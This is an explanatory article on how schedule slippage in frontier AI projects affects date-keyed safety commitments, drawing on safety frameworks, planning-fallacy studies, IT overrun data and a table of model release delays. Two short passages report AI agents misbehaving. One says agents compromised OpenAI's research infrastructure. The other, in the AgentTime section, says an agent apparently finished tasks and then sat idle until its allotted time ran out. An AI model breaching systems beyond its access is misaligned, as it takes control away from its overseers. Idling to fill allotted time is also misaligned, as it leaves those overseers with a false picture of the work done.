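# Schedule slippage in AI development and safety commitments tied to dates

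## Slippage, safety promises and what it means for a promise to hold

Slippage is how long after its planned date a project stage finishes. It is common when companies build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. These companies also make safety promises, which include testing a model for dangerous abilities before selling it, publishing what they learn, protecting it from theft, and sometimes holding it back. Most of these promises fall due at a particular time. If a project runs late, a promise may come due while the model is still in training, or come due as planned with little time left for the work it requires.

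A delay of a few weeks matters a good deal in AI development. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put off the training of the company's next model by at least six weeks to work on safety. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic chose its delay, but a developer that loses six weeks by accident loses as much ground to its competitors and has a strong reason to make up the time elsewhere.

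### From plan to release

The developer first decides how large the model will be, secures the chips and data, and sets target dates. The model then goes through pretraining, a long stage in which it learns from very large amounts of data, and post-training, which shapes its skills and behaviour. Safety evaluation is supposed to come next. Staff, and sometimes outside testers, test whether the model could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon. They often work on a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. Internal deployment is the use of the model by the company's own staff, often before any public release. At release the developer normally publishes a system card, which reports the model's safety tests.

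The stages overlap. Testers evaluate early checkpoints during post-training, and engineers may be using a model before testing is finished.

AI development can fall behind schedule at any stage. Chips arrive late, a pretraining run breaks down and engineers restart it from an earlier checkpoint, or a round of post-training makes the model worse at something and the team repeats it. Testing can overrun too. Safety evaluation is in a difficult position because it can't start until a model is fit to test, so earlier delays push it back, and the launch comes straight after it. The evaluation window is the time between having a model fit to test and launching it or putting it to use, and both its start and its end can move.

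METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives a fairly full list of the points in development to which safety promises attach. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, based this template for developers mostly on European and Californian rules and does not recommend it as ideal. A developer that followed it would start assessing risks when pretraining starts and run lighter tests each time "effective compute" doubled. Effective compute counts better methods as well as raw computation, so tripling both the computation and the efficiency of the methods multiplies it by nine. The developer would test again after each phase of post-training, and before giving new teams access, giving the model new tools, or using it to run significant internal operations. It would do the full assessment before putting the model on the market.

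Nearly all of these checks are tied to events in the project, so a change in the project's schedule also changes when they happen. One check follows the calendar, requiring the developer to repeat the full assessment of its most capable model on the market at least every six months. METR's template waives the repeat if a more capable model will reach the market in less than a month, so this safety duty depends on a forecast. If the new model is then delayed, the older one stays on the market past its six months without a new assessment.

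The template follows the European Commission in counting a model's life from the start of the large pretraining run. That excludes the planning stage, when the developer sets the dates.

### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Many of these promises appear in safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when they find them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a retrospective by someone who developed the idea with METR, gives the original reasoning. A company would declare that it is unsafe to train a model with capability X without mitigations Y, and the declaration would push the company to get Y ready.

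Safety frameworks became common after an agreement in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text of these voluntary commitments. Each company had to publish a framework on severe risks by the next AI summit, in France. The company had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and explain how it would stay within them. If no mitigation could keep a risk below the threshold, it was not to develop or deploy the model. Signatories could change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

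Having a date was an improvement. At an earlier summit, at Bletchley in England in 2023, four large developers had agreed to open their models to testing before deployment. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) relayed a Politico report that three of the four had not yet given the British AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024. Because the agreement had no stated date, it was hard to tell whether they had broken it or had just not yet acted on it.

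Four more companies joined after Seoul, bringing the number of signatories to twenty. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve of them had published frameworks by December 2025. An undated METR list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covers the other eight. Six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published no framework, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Some of the companies' voluntary commitments have since become law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

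All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison describe how the company will update the framework, but only nine set out when or how often it will run evaluations, and only eight contain conditions for halting development. Companies can therefore revise any promise in these frameworks, and not every promise is tied to a specific time. Anthropic has revised its framework often. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions, five of them from between February and July 2026.

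### Four ways for a promise to fall due

What slippage does to a promise depends on what makes the promise fall due, and on that basis there are four kinds.

A *date-keyed commitment* is due on a stated calendar date, regardless of the state of the models. Examples include the Seoul promise to publish a framework by the French summit and the dated goals in the safety roadmap on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026).

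A *release-keyed commitment* is one that a developer must meet before or when it releases a model. When Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly, its policy requires it to publish an analysis of the new model's risks. The policy sets no calendar date for this analysis, which is due whenever the model launches.

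A *capability trigger* is a level of model ability at which the developer must act. METR quotes one that OpenAI set for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" level if it can meaningfully help people with only a basic technical background create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI may not deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the higher "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

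A *waiting period* is a fixed length of time after an event, such as the end of training, during which the developer may not use the model for a given purpose. According to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026), Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model in research on improving future models.

Real promises often mix these kinds. OpenAI's duty starts from a capability, but at the High level it comes due at release. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that a model in internal deployment could pose risks, from misalignment or from automated research, that significantly exceed those it has analysed in public. Staff can keep using the model during those 30 days, so the rule is not a waiting period, even though it has a fixed length.

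### When a promise holds

Two things need settling about any promise that has met a late project: what became of it, and whether it protected anyone.

A safety promise has four possible outcomes: the developer keeps it, keeps it late, rewrites it or drops it. More than one of these can happen in quick succession. Anthropic, for example, kept a promise late and then rewrote it. Its first policy called for a round of evaluations every three months. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late, and in the same announcement it lengthened the interval to six months.

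Rewriting is the hardest outcome to judge. Anthropic calls its policy a living document, and the Seoul text expressly lets companies change course if they explain why. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the February 2026 rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. The earlier policy committed Anthropic to reducing the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new one drops that commitment. Anthropic's stated reason is that if one careful company paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Giving that reason publicly meets the Seoul terms, but it does little for anyone who, say, took a job because of the old wording.

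It seems fair, then, to record a rewritten promise as rewritten, and to note whether the new version requires less of the company and whether the company changed it because it was about to break the original. Anthropic sets itself nearly this standard for its roadmap, where it commits to trying not to lower a goal simply because it cannot reach it.

Outsiders sometimes cannot tell whether a company has kept a safety promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve frameworks and found the commitments vague enough to make this difficult to determine. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would have scored 54% in that assessment, three times the median score.

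A developer can keep a safety promise on time without protecting anyone. A safety test protects people if its result can still change what the developer does, and a safeguard protects them if it is in place before the danger arrives. Under Anthropic's 30-day rule, an analysis that appears on day 29 is on time, but the model may have been in use inside the company throughout. The analysis cannot have prevented any harm during those 29 days, though it can inform outsiders and may affect what the company does next.

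The three-day overrun suggests the opposite. Anthropic said the delay let its teams improve their elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can, and that a longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. If so, the late tests protected people better than punctual ones would have. But the only source for this is Anthropic, which conceded in the same announcement that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. A tester who fails to draw out what a model can do will report it as safer than it is, even if the report is on time.

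It is therefore much harder to establish whether a safety promise provided protection than whether it was kept on time. Anyone can check a date, but judging whether a test or safeguard made a difference requires knowing what the developer would have done without it, and developers publish little about that.

### A project that runs five weeks late

A hypothetical project helps distinguish the effects of slippage. A developer plans to finish training a model in week 20, spend eight weeks on safety tests, and launch in week 28. It has also promised to complete a security upgrade by week 28 to make the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) harder to steal.

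Training in fact ends in week 25, so the slippage is five weeks.

The launch and the security upgrade happen to be planned for the same week, but they depend on different work. The launch can't happen until the model has been trained and then tested. The upgrade is the job of a security team that may be on schedule and barely aware that the training is late. The plan also has no entry for the week in which the model first becomes capable of something dangerous, which could fall before week 20, after week 25, or anywhere between.

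## Why training runs and research projects finish late

The hypothetical developer's training took 25 weeks instead of 20, an overrun of 25%. Large computing projects often run about as late. *Overspend?* (2013), an analysis of risk in public-sector IT, found that the typical project kept to its budget but took 24% longer than expected. Nobody can give a comparable figure for AI training because developers publish so little about their schedules. Most of what researchers know about lateness comes from other fields.

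### How people misjudge their own work

The planning fallacy is the belief that one's own project will go to plan, despite knowing that most similar projects have run late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in 1979. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested it on 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada, all in the last semester of an honours thesis. Each student predicted when they would hand the thesis in. They also gave one date for the best possible case and another for the worst. The course coordinator recorded when the theses arrived.

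On average, the students predicted they would finish in 33.9 days but took 55.5, or 64% longer. Fewer than a third finished by their best-estimate date, and slightly more than half missed even their worst-case date. These averages understate the delay because they exclude four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later.

The students' predictions were a good guide to which theses would take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times, though they were a poor guide to how long each thesis would take. Someone who knew the usual size of the error could have corrected for much of it.

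The students should have been able to judge the size of the error from their own experience, and later experiments in the same paper examined why they didn't. When students thought aloud while predicting, they mostly described how the coming task would go. They attributed earlier failures to outside causes that were temporary and specific to the occasion, so the failures seemed irrelevant to the next task. The bias disappeared when the experimenters told students to connect relevant past experience with their prediction. People predicting someone else's completion time made more use of the past, but they overestimated how long the task would take.

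A student writing a thesis is very different from a company with thousands of chips, but the bias also appears in professional work. Buehler and colleagues cite an earlier study in which professional engineers consistently underestimated how long power station overhauls would take, and *Backward planning*, a later paper on the same bias, lists evidence from personal, academic and work tasks. Promoters of big construction schemes sometimes deliberately understate the time to get approval. An AI company seeking investors may be tempted to do the same, though the students finished late even without that motive.

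In a classroom survey, students said they had finished about two thirds of their projects later than they expected, and about three quarters on the day of the deadline. This bears on launch dates because a project can run well past its predicted finish without the deadline moving, which uses up the slack between the two.

### IT projects and the long tail

Large IT projects resemble AI development more closely, because they involve teams, budgets and contracts. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) compared plans with results for 1,471 of them, 92% from public agencies. The average project cost 27% more than its budget, but about one in six had cost overruns averaging 200% and schedule overruns averaging almost 70%.

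In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) collected data on 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014, including both planned and actual costs for 4,677 of them. The median project cost what its planners had estimated, but on average projects cost 1.8 times their estimates. The difference comes from a minority of projects with very large overruns, which statisticians call a long or fat tail. In a later clarification, Flyvbjerg and colleagues reported that 495 projects, about one in ten, cost more than double their estimates.

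In the study's data, a power law describes the tail of the overruns well, meaning that each doubling of the overrun ratio cuts the number of projects by the same proportion. The fitted exponent is 2.3 for cost and 3.3 for the 962 projects with schedule data, and a higher exponent means a thinner tail. These exponents imply that about 41% of the projects in the tail that reach a given multiple of their planned cost go on to reach twice that multiple. For duration, the share is about 20%. The schedule fit is less secure because the test shows only that the data are compatible with a power law.

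Some projects take several times as long as planned, but they are rarer than projects that cost several times as much. Moderate delays are common. *Double Whammy* (2013) gives an average schedule overrun of 55% for three out of four projects and nearly 70% for the runaway ones. *Overspend?* reports that a normal project was 24% late, while a runaway one was 41% late but 130% over budget. Both analyses group projects by cost, so some extreme delays may be hidden in the ordinary groups. Still, a project can be well behind schedule without having other problems.

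The true record is probably worse than these figures. Only 29 of the 367 firms that Flyvbjerg and colleagues approached agreed to share data, and firms that track their projects carefully may run them better. The sample also leaves out cancelled projects.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the long tail of overruns comes from connections between a system's parts. They simulated a project with 300 components, about half of them unconnected to anything and one connected to 75 others. In each of 5,000 trials, one component overran and passed its overrun on to the components linked to it. Most trials did limited damage, a few did enormous damage, and the results were compatible with a power law. The simulation shows that connections could produce the tail, but it doesn't establish that they do so in real projects. It also assumes, for simplicity, that every knock-on overrun is as large as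 the original.

### Forecasting from similar projects

The standard remedy for optimistic estimates is reference-class forecasting, which starts from the outcomes of similar projects and gives less weight to the plan for the current one. According to *Planning for the planning fallacy*, the planner collects a sample of comparable past projects, finds the distribution of the quantity being estimated, such as duration, and then places the new project in that distribution. Flyvbjerg and Budzier report that such techniques have become mandatory for big public projects in Britain and Denmark.

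Suppose a developer has finished ten training projects and divides each one's actual duration by its planned duration. The ratios are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.6. The engineers say the next project will take 20 weeks. The median ratio is 1.15, so a 23-week schedule would give the project an even chance of finishing on time. The mean is 1.35, which gives an average duration of 27 weeks. Eight of the ten projects took at most 1.5 times as long as planned, so a 30-week schedule would give about an 80% chance.

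Reference-class forecasting depends on someone deciding which past projects count as similar, which is harder for frontier AI than for roads or payroll systems. A developer has built only a handful of frontier models, each with more computation and newer methods than the one before. Its engineers can always argue that last year's delays came from a problem they have since fixed. They may be right, but the students said much the same about their past failures.

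### What goes wrong in AI training

A developer often can't know what a training method will produce without running it. Small trial runs help, and scaling laws let researchers use them to predict how a model's average error will fall as they add computation. But average error is a poor guide to particular skills, and a change that improves a small model may not improve a large one. If the finished model disappoints, the team has to repeat some of the work.

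The work also has many steps that depend on each other. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), a report on how the company's researchers use AI, describes the sequence. Researchers design an improvement, write tests for it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and then add the ideas that worked to a main training run. A failure at any step can hold up all the others, much as problems in one component of the simulated IT project spread to the rest.

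Training can also become unstable, with the model's error suddenly jumping instead of falling steadily. Engineers then go back to an earlier checkpoint and change the settings or skip the data that seemed to cause the jump. But the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported in 2025 that it had pretrained its Kimi K2 model without any such jumps.

Hardware failures often interrupt large training runs. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models, now rather old, reports that a run on about 16,000 chips stopped 466 times in 54 days. Of those stops, 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Meta traced roughly 78% of these to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The chips still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, because software restarted the run from a checkpoint in nearly every case and staff had to step in substantially only three times.

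Comparable counts for the frontier runs of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. If chips failed as often as they did for Meta, a run on 100,000 of them would stop about every half hour. Developers can plan for failures this frequent, because hundreds of small stoppages add up to about the same total from one run to the next. If a developer knows it will lose 10% of its time, it can include that in the schedule. Long delays come from rare, large failures, such as faulty data that is discovered only after two months.

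Data faults tend to appear late because the tests that reveal them come late. In *Five Fatal Assumptions*, Soundaramourty, Kilic and Chenchaiah (2026) point out that corrupted data may show up only during training, and bias only during evaluation.

When chips or data centres are late, the developer depends on a construction project, and hiring more AI researchers won't make a power connection arrive sooner. Construction has a long history of lateness. For example, the Sydney Opera House was originally expected to be finished in early 1963, but a scaled-down version opened in 1973.

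Safety problems can stop training too. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI shut down the service it used for training, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. On 7 August it added further restrictions after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. According to OpenAI, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models then fell by 59.2% within a week. Researchers moved most of the freed chips to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop, so the company's research as a whole barely slowed even though work on Astra slowed a great deal. OpenAI doesn't say how much later it finished the affected models.

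Revising the plan can cause further delay. *Optimizing Task Completion Time Updates Using POMDPs* (Eddy, Yel and colleagues, 2026) models a manager who receives uncertain progress reports and must decide each week whether to change the announced completion date. In the simulation, each change has a 40% chance of adding one week to the project and a 10% chance of adding three, an average of 0.7 weeks, because people have to reallocate resources and redo work. These probabilities are illustrative and not drawn from a real project. Still, a manager might reasonably keep announcing a date they no longer quite believe because changing it could delay the project further.

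### An argument that AI projects defy estimation

Soundaramourty and colleagues at the networking company Cisco argue that familiar ways of estimating software work fail for AI. They criticize T-shirt sizing, in which a team labels each job small, medium, large or extra-large by comparing it with past jobs. They say the method relies on five assumptions that AI projects violate: that effort grows in proportion to the size of a job, that experience carries over, that extra staff shorten the work, that teams can build the parts separately, and that everyone will agree when the job is done.

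A team must train a frontier model before evaluating it, and adding staff doesn't make the chips compute faster. A safety test can also reopen work that the engineers thought was complete.

The paper's overall argument rests on reasoning, supported by findings from other work that mostly aren't about schedules. For example, the finding that language models perform 39% worse on average in conversations of several turns than when they receive everything at once doesn't show how late any project finished. The claim that raising accuracy from 85% to 95% often takes ten times the effort isn't backed by project data. The paper is also mainly about companies that build products on top of language models, and their problems differ from those of pretraining.

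The paper's one worked case, a support tool for engineers, is synthetic. The initial estimate is six to eight weeks, and problems found at five stages add a total of 11 to 14 weeks. The sum is 17 to 22 weeks, but the revised estimate is 12 to 16, which is possible only if the team does some of the extra tasks in parallel. The authors describe their evidence as qualitative and say they haven't tested their alternative, which is to re-estimate the project at a series of decision points.

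They also list, as future work, a dataset comparing estimates of AI projects with how long the projects took. No such systematic dataset appears to exist. Eddy and colleagues looked for a dataset on projects of any type that regularly updated the estimated completion date and also gave the actual one, but found only initial and final estimates or occasional updates from very large projects. Without such data, nobody can say whether AI projects run later than other software, or whether the usual overrun is 20% or 100%. An outsider who wants to use reference-class forecasting for a training run has to borrow a reference class from another industry.

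### A model of restarts

A sensible plan can still be late on average. Suppose a training run takes 90 days, has a 0.3 probability of failing, and gives no sign of failure until the end. The developer repeats the run until it succeeds, with the same probability of failure each time. The average number of runs is 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43, so the expected time is about 129 days.

| Runs needed | Total time | Probability |
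|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 days | 70% |
| 2 | 180 days | 21% |
| 3 or more | 270 days or more | 9% |

The median run takes 90 days, so a manager who asks how long such a run usually takes will correctly be told "90 days". On average, however, projects finish 39 days later than that. A run can end 90 or 180 days late but can never end early, so no early finishes offset the delays.

Adding the average delay to the plan doesn't help much. A developer that allows 129 days will still be late 30% of the time, because no project finishes between day 90 and day 180. To be on time 90% of the time, it must allow 180 days, double the usual duration, and it would then usually finish the model three months early. Few companies would plan that way with competitors close behind.

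Suppose the project consists of three such stages in a row. Each has a 70% chance of succeeding at the first attempt and finishing on time, but all three do so only 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The planned duration is 270 days, while the median is 360 and the average is 386. Adding up the typical durations of the stages therefore underestimates the typical duration of the project.

Testing checkpoints during training reduces delays by revealing failures earlier. If it reveals each failure on day 30 instead of day 90, the expected time for a single stage falls from 129 days to about 103.

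The model also gives every project the same risk. Suppose instead that half of projects are easy, with a failure probability of 0.1 per run, and half are hard, with a probability of 0.5, and nobody can tell which is which. The first run still succeeds 70% of the time, but the average rises to 140 days and the share taking 270 days or more rises from 9% to 13%. After two failures the project is almost certainly a hard one, and its expected remaining time is about 177 days, compared with 140 for a new project. A manager who assumes that a troubled project is due for some luck will therefore tend to underestimate the time it still needs.

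The probability of 0.3 is invented, and few pretraining runs fail completely, since engineers can return to a checkpoint. The arithmetic fits post-training better, where teams do sometimes repeat a whole round.

### Whether AI agents change this

AI systems now do a good deal of the work of building AI. OpenAI measured how much in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

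Agents' strength in monitoring helps keep projects on schedule, because an agent that watches a run all night may catch a failure on day 30 that people would have found on day 90. But OpenAI says in its September report that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and that the work agents do worst will take up more and more of researchers' time. Computing power also limits how much time agents can save. If a project needs 60 days of human work followed by 90 days of computation, agents that halve the human work shorten the project from 150 days to 120, or by 20%.

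Faster work doesn't necessarily reduce slippage, either. A manager who expects AI agents to save 30 days will take those days out of the plan. If the agents save only 15, the project finishes sooner than it would have without them but still 15 days late.

Agents might also forecast better than people. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three agents to predict how long they would need for each of 222 tasks in areas such as coding, computer use and automated research, then timed them in separate runs. The agents mostly overestimated, the reverse of the planning fallacy. GPT-5.6 Sol overestimated 83% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 66% and Claude Fable 5.1 63%. Sol's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 3.8, Astra's by 2.9 and Fable's by 2.6.

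A planner could correct some of this error. Sol's forecasts were fairly consistently about three times too long, so dividing them by three would remove much of the error. Fable's were only 1.3 times too long on average, so most of its error was scatter in both directions, which no single multiplier can fix. The tasks were also short. Each of the three agents had a median forecast of 15 minutes and a median actual time between 6 and 13 minutes. *AgentTime* doesn't test forecasts of training projects, which involve months of work by many people and machines.

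In a separate experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told the agents how long to work. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, though its forecasts had been poor. The students also met deadlines but missed their own predictions. But in 14 of the 158 runs that the researchers could classify, Astra appeared to finish the task and then sat idle, in some cases until the time was up. A developer that gives an agent two days to test a model for dangerous abilities would have to read the logs to find out how much of that time the agent spent testing.

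## Announced and actual dates of frontier models

The record of slippage in the launch dates of well-known AI models is small and uneven. The table covers ten models and one research goal for which someone named a date in advance. "Company" marks a date that the developer or its chief executive gave publicly, and "press" marks one that journalists reported, usually from unnamed insiders. Slippage runs from the last day of the first period named, so a model due in June is late from 1 July. For unreleased models, the count stops at 7 December 2026.

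| Model or goal | First date | Later dates | Outcome | Slippage (days) | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion (OpenAI) | Mid-2024 (press) | December 2024 (press) | Came out as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 | 242 | Disappointing training results |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Mid-2024 (press) | Later in 2025 (company) | Came out on 7 August 2025 | 403 | Orion fell short |
| Claude 3.5 Opus (Anthropic) | End of 2024 (company) | None | Never came out | No end date | Poor economics (press) |
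| Grok 3 (xAI) | End of 2024 (company) | None | Came out on 17 February 2025 | 48 | None given |
| Behemoth (Meta) | April 2025 (press) | June, then autumn 2025 or later (press) | Never came out | No end date | Too little improvement |
| Grok 5 (xAI, now SpaceX) | End of 2025 (company) | Early 2026, then early 2027 (company) | Still to come | 341 so far | None given |
| Avocado (Meta) | March 2026 (press) | May 2026 or later (press) | Came out as Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 | 8 | Weaker than rival models |
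| DeepSeek V4 | Mid-February 2026 (press) | None | Preview came out in late April 2026 | About 65 | None given |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro (Google) | June 2026 (company) | July (press), 17 July (leakers) | Cancelled; Gemini 4 Argon came out on 13 October 2026 | 105, to Argon | Weak coding |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceX) | July 2026 (company) | 9 July (company) | Came out on 9 July 2026 | 0 | – |
| Automated research intern (OpenAI) | September 2026 (company) | None | OpenAI declared the goal met on 6 September 2026 | 0 | – |

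A delay counted in days doesn't show how far ahead the forecast was made. In July 2024, Elon Musk said Grok 3 would arrive at the end of that year, about six months later. It took roughly 25% longer than that, an overrun similar to that of a typical public-sector IT project. Google forecast that Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in only 42 days, but its replacement arrived after 147 days, three and a half times as long.

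### Company dates, press reports and leaks

GPT-5 was more than a year late by OpenAI's original internal plan but on time by its public announcement. The Decoder's *Meta's Behemoth AI model delay signals struggles to match new paradigms* says that OpenAI originally planned to launch the model by mid-2024. In February 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that GPT-4.5 would come first and GPT-5 later in the year, and OpenAI kept to that schedule.

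Orion was OpenAI's code name for the model it had hoped to call GPT-5. In October 2024, press reports said Orion would launch that December, which Altman dismissed as fake news. Orion didn't launch that month, but the reports may have been wrong or OpenAI may have changed its plan afterwards. When Orion's results disappointed, OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 and built a different model to call GPT-5.

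Similarly, Meta's Behemoth failed to appear when planned, but Meta had never announced a date. According to The Decoder, the launch was meant to coincide with Meta's developer conference in April 2025. Nusca (2025), in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Meta moved it to June and then to "fall or later", and notes that the company had never publicly committed to any of these dates.

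Dates from insiders can also be too late. In March 2026 the press reported that Meta had delayed Avocado, its next large model, until at least May. Meta released it in early April under the name Muse Spark. An insider may know only a target that managers set to speed up work, or a cautious fallback date that the team then beats.

*The February Model Blitz* (Jordamøn, 2026) traces the expected release date of DeepSeek V4 to a January Reuters story. Reuters cited The Information, which cited people with direct knowledge of the project who expected a release around the Lunar New Year on 17 February. DeepSeek itself said nothing before or after.

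Gemini 3.5 Pro has the most fully documented schedule, with one date from the company, one from the press and one from a leak. At Google's developer conference on 19 May 2026, chief executive Sundar Pichai said the company was already using the model internally. A blog post titled *Gemini 3.5 Pro* quotes him as adding, "we look forward to rolling it out next month". In late June, IT之家's *消息称谷歌Gemini 3.5 Pro发布时间推迟至7月，旨在优化模型性能* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider story, reported that Google had moved the launch to July to collect more feedback from early testers.

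In mid-July, leakers on social media claimed that Gemini 3.5 Pro would launch in 48 hours. 新智元's *突发叫停！Gemini 3.5 Pro难产，谷歌跌入失望陷阱* (the title begins "Sudden halt!") describes the excitement over a supposed release date of 17 July, which lasted until Bloomberg reported that the model was months behind. Headlines about a last-minute cancellation followed, but there is no sign that Google ever set the 17 July date. Google had already missed the June date that it did set.

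In early September, Google's website still listed the model as "coming soon" (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). On 30 September Google announced Gemini 4 Argon instead. Google had cancelled 3.5 Pro, according to The News International's *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). Argon became generally available on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*).

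Musk's dates for Grok 5 have moved at least twice. In August 2025 he said it would be out before the end of that year, and by November he was giving the first quarter of 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) that it was still unreleased on 7 December 2026. When asked on 10 November 2026, Musk said that a smaller model, Grok 4.8, could not beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 but that Grok 5 should, perhaps in another two or three months, which would mean January or February 2027.

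### Dates that developers met

Musk has not been late with every model. He promised Grok 4.5 for July 2026, and PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) reported on 8 July that the public would get it the next day. That date was easier to meet than Grok 5's because Grok 4.5 was already in beta testing.

OpenAI's "automated research intern" is the most ambitious target that a developer has declared met. Sam Altman first announced it in a livestream in October 2025, when he said OpenAI planned to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). He called these internal goals and said that OpenAI might fail to reach them.

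On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had reached its first goal, an automated research intern. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and judged the result itself.

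The definition is also fairly easy to satisfy, because it sets no minimum success rate and no limit on how much help the system may have. The data behind the announcement include success rates on real research tasks, but an AI classifier judged whether the agents succeeded, and OpenAI left out the cases where the classifier was uncertain. Even on tasks of two to eight hours, well short of a few days, OpenAI's agents often failed or needed human help.

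OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Six hours of agent work on a failed experiment count as much as six hours on a successful one.

It is unclear whether OpenAI lowered its standard to meet the date. About six months before the deadline, AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* described the promised system as one that would run experiments autonomously, analyse data and make small scientific discoveries. The September definition doesn't require any discoveries, and it keeps a person in charge. But the earlier wording is a website's paraphrase, and "intern" always suggested someone who works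 under supervision. OpenAI probably has a system that fits its definition, though nobody outside the company was in a position to rule that it didn't.

OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it describes as a system that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). Harvey had described the 2028 system as one that handles entire research projects autonomously. The September announcement doesn't say how to test whether OpenAI has met the goal, so a dispute over that in 2028 seems likely.

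If OpenAI misses that date, the delay may be deliberate, because the company says it will slow or stop development of systems it can't sufficiently safeguard. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a call for AI companies to slow down voluntarily as the company announced its progress.

### Why the list is biased

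Nine of the eleven entries in the table missed their first date, but this is very weak evidence of how often frontier models run late, partly because late models get more coverage. Suppose developers name dates for 40 models, and 20 of the models are late. If journalists write about 80% of the late models and 20% of the punctual ones, a reader will find 16 late models and four punctual ones and conclude that 80% of models are late.

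The coverage of February 2026 shows the tendency. Jordamøn's article lists new models that month from OpenAI, Anthropic, Zhipu AI, ByteDance and MiniMax, but calls DeepSeek's silence the most interesting thing about the release calendar. That is a reasonable focus for a journalist, but someone who later searches for news about release dates will find a lot about DeepSeek's V4 and almost nothing about whether the other models were on time.

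Another problem is that many developers announce no date, or announce one only when the model is ready, in which case they nearly always meet it. The developers who name dates months ahead are an unusual group. Musk alone gave half of the first dates in the table that came from companies, so those entries partly reflect his habits.

Developers can also release a model on time with reduced capabilities, or late under a different name, which makes the record look better than it should. Nusca suggested that Meta could release Behemoth sooner by limiting its capabilities. If Meta had done so in June 2025, the table would show a modest delay but not the reduction in capabilities. Orion was 242 days late if GPT-4.5 was the product OpenAI had been planning, and 403 days late if only a model good enough to be called GPT-5 counts.

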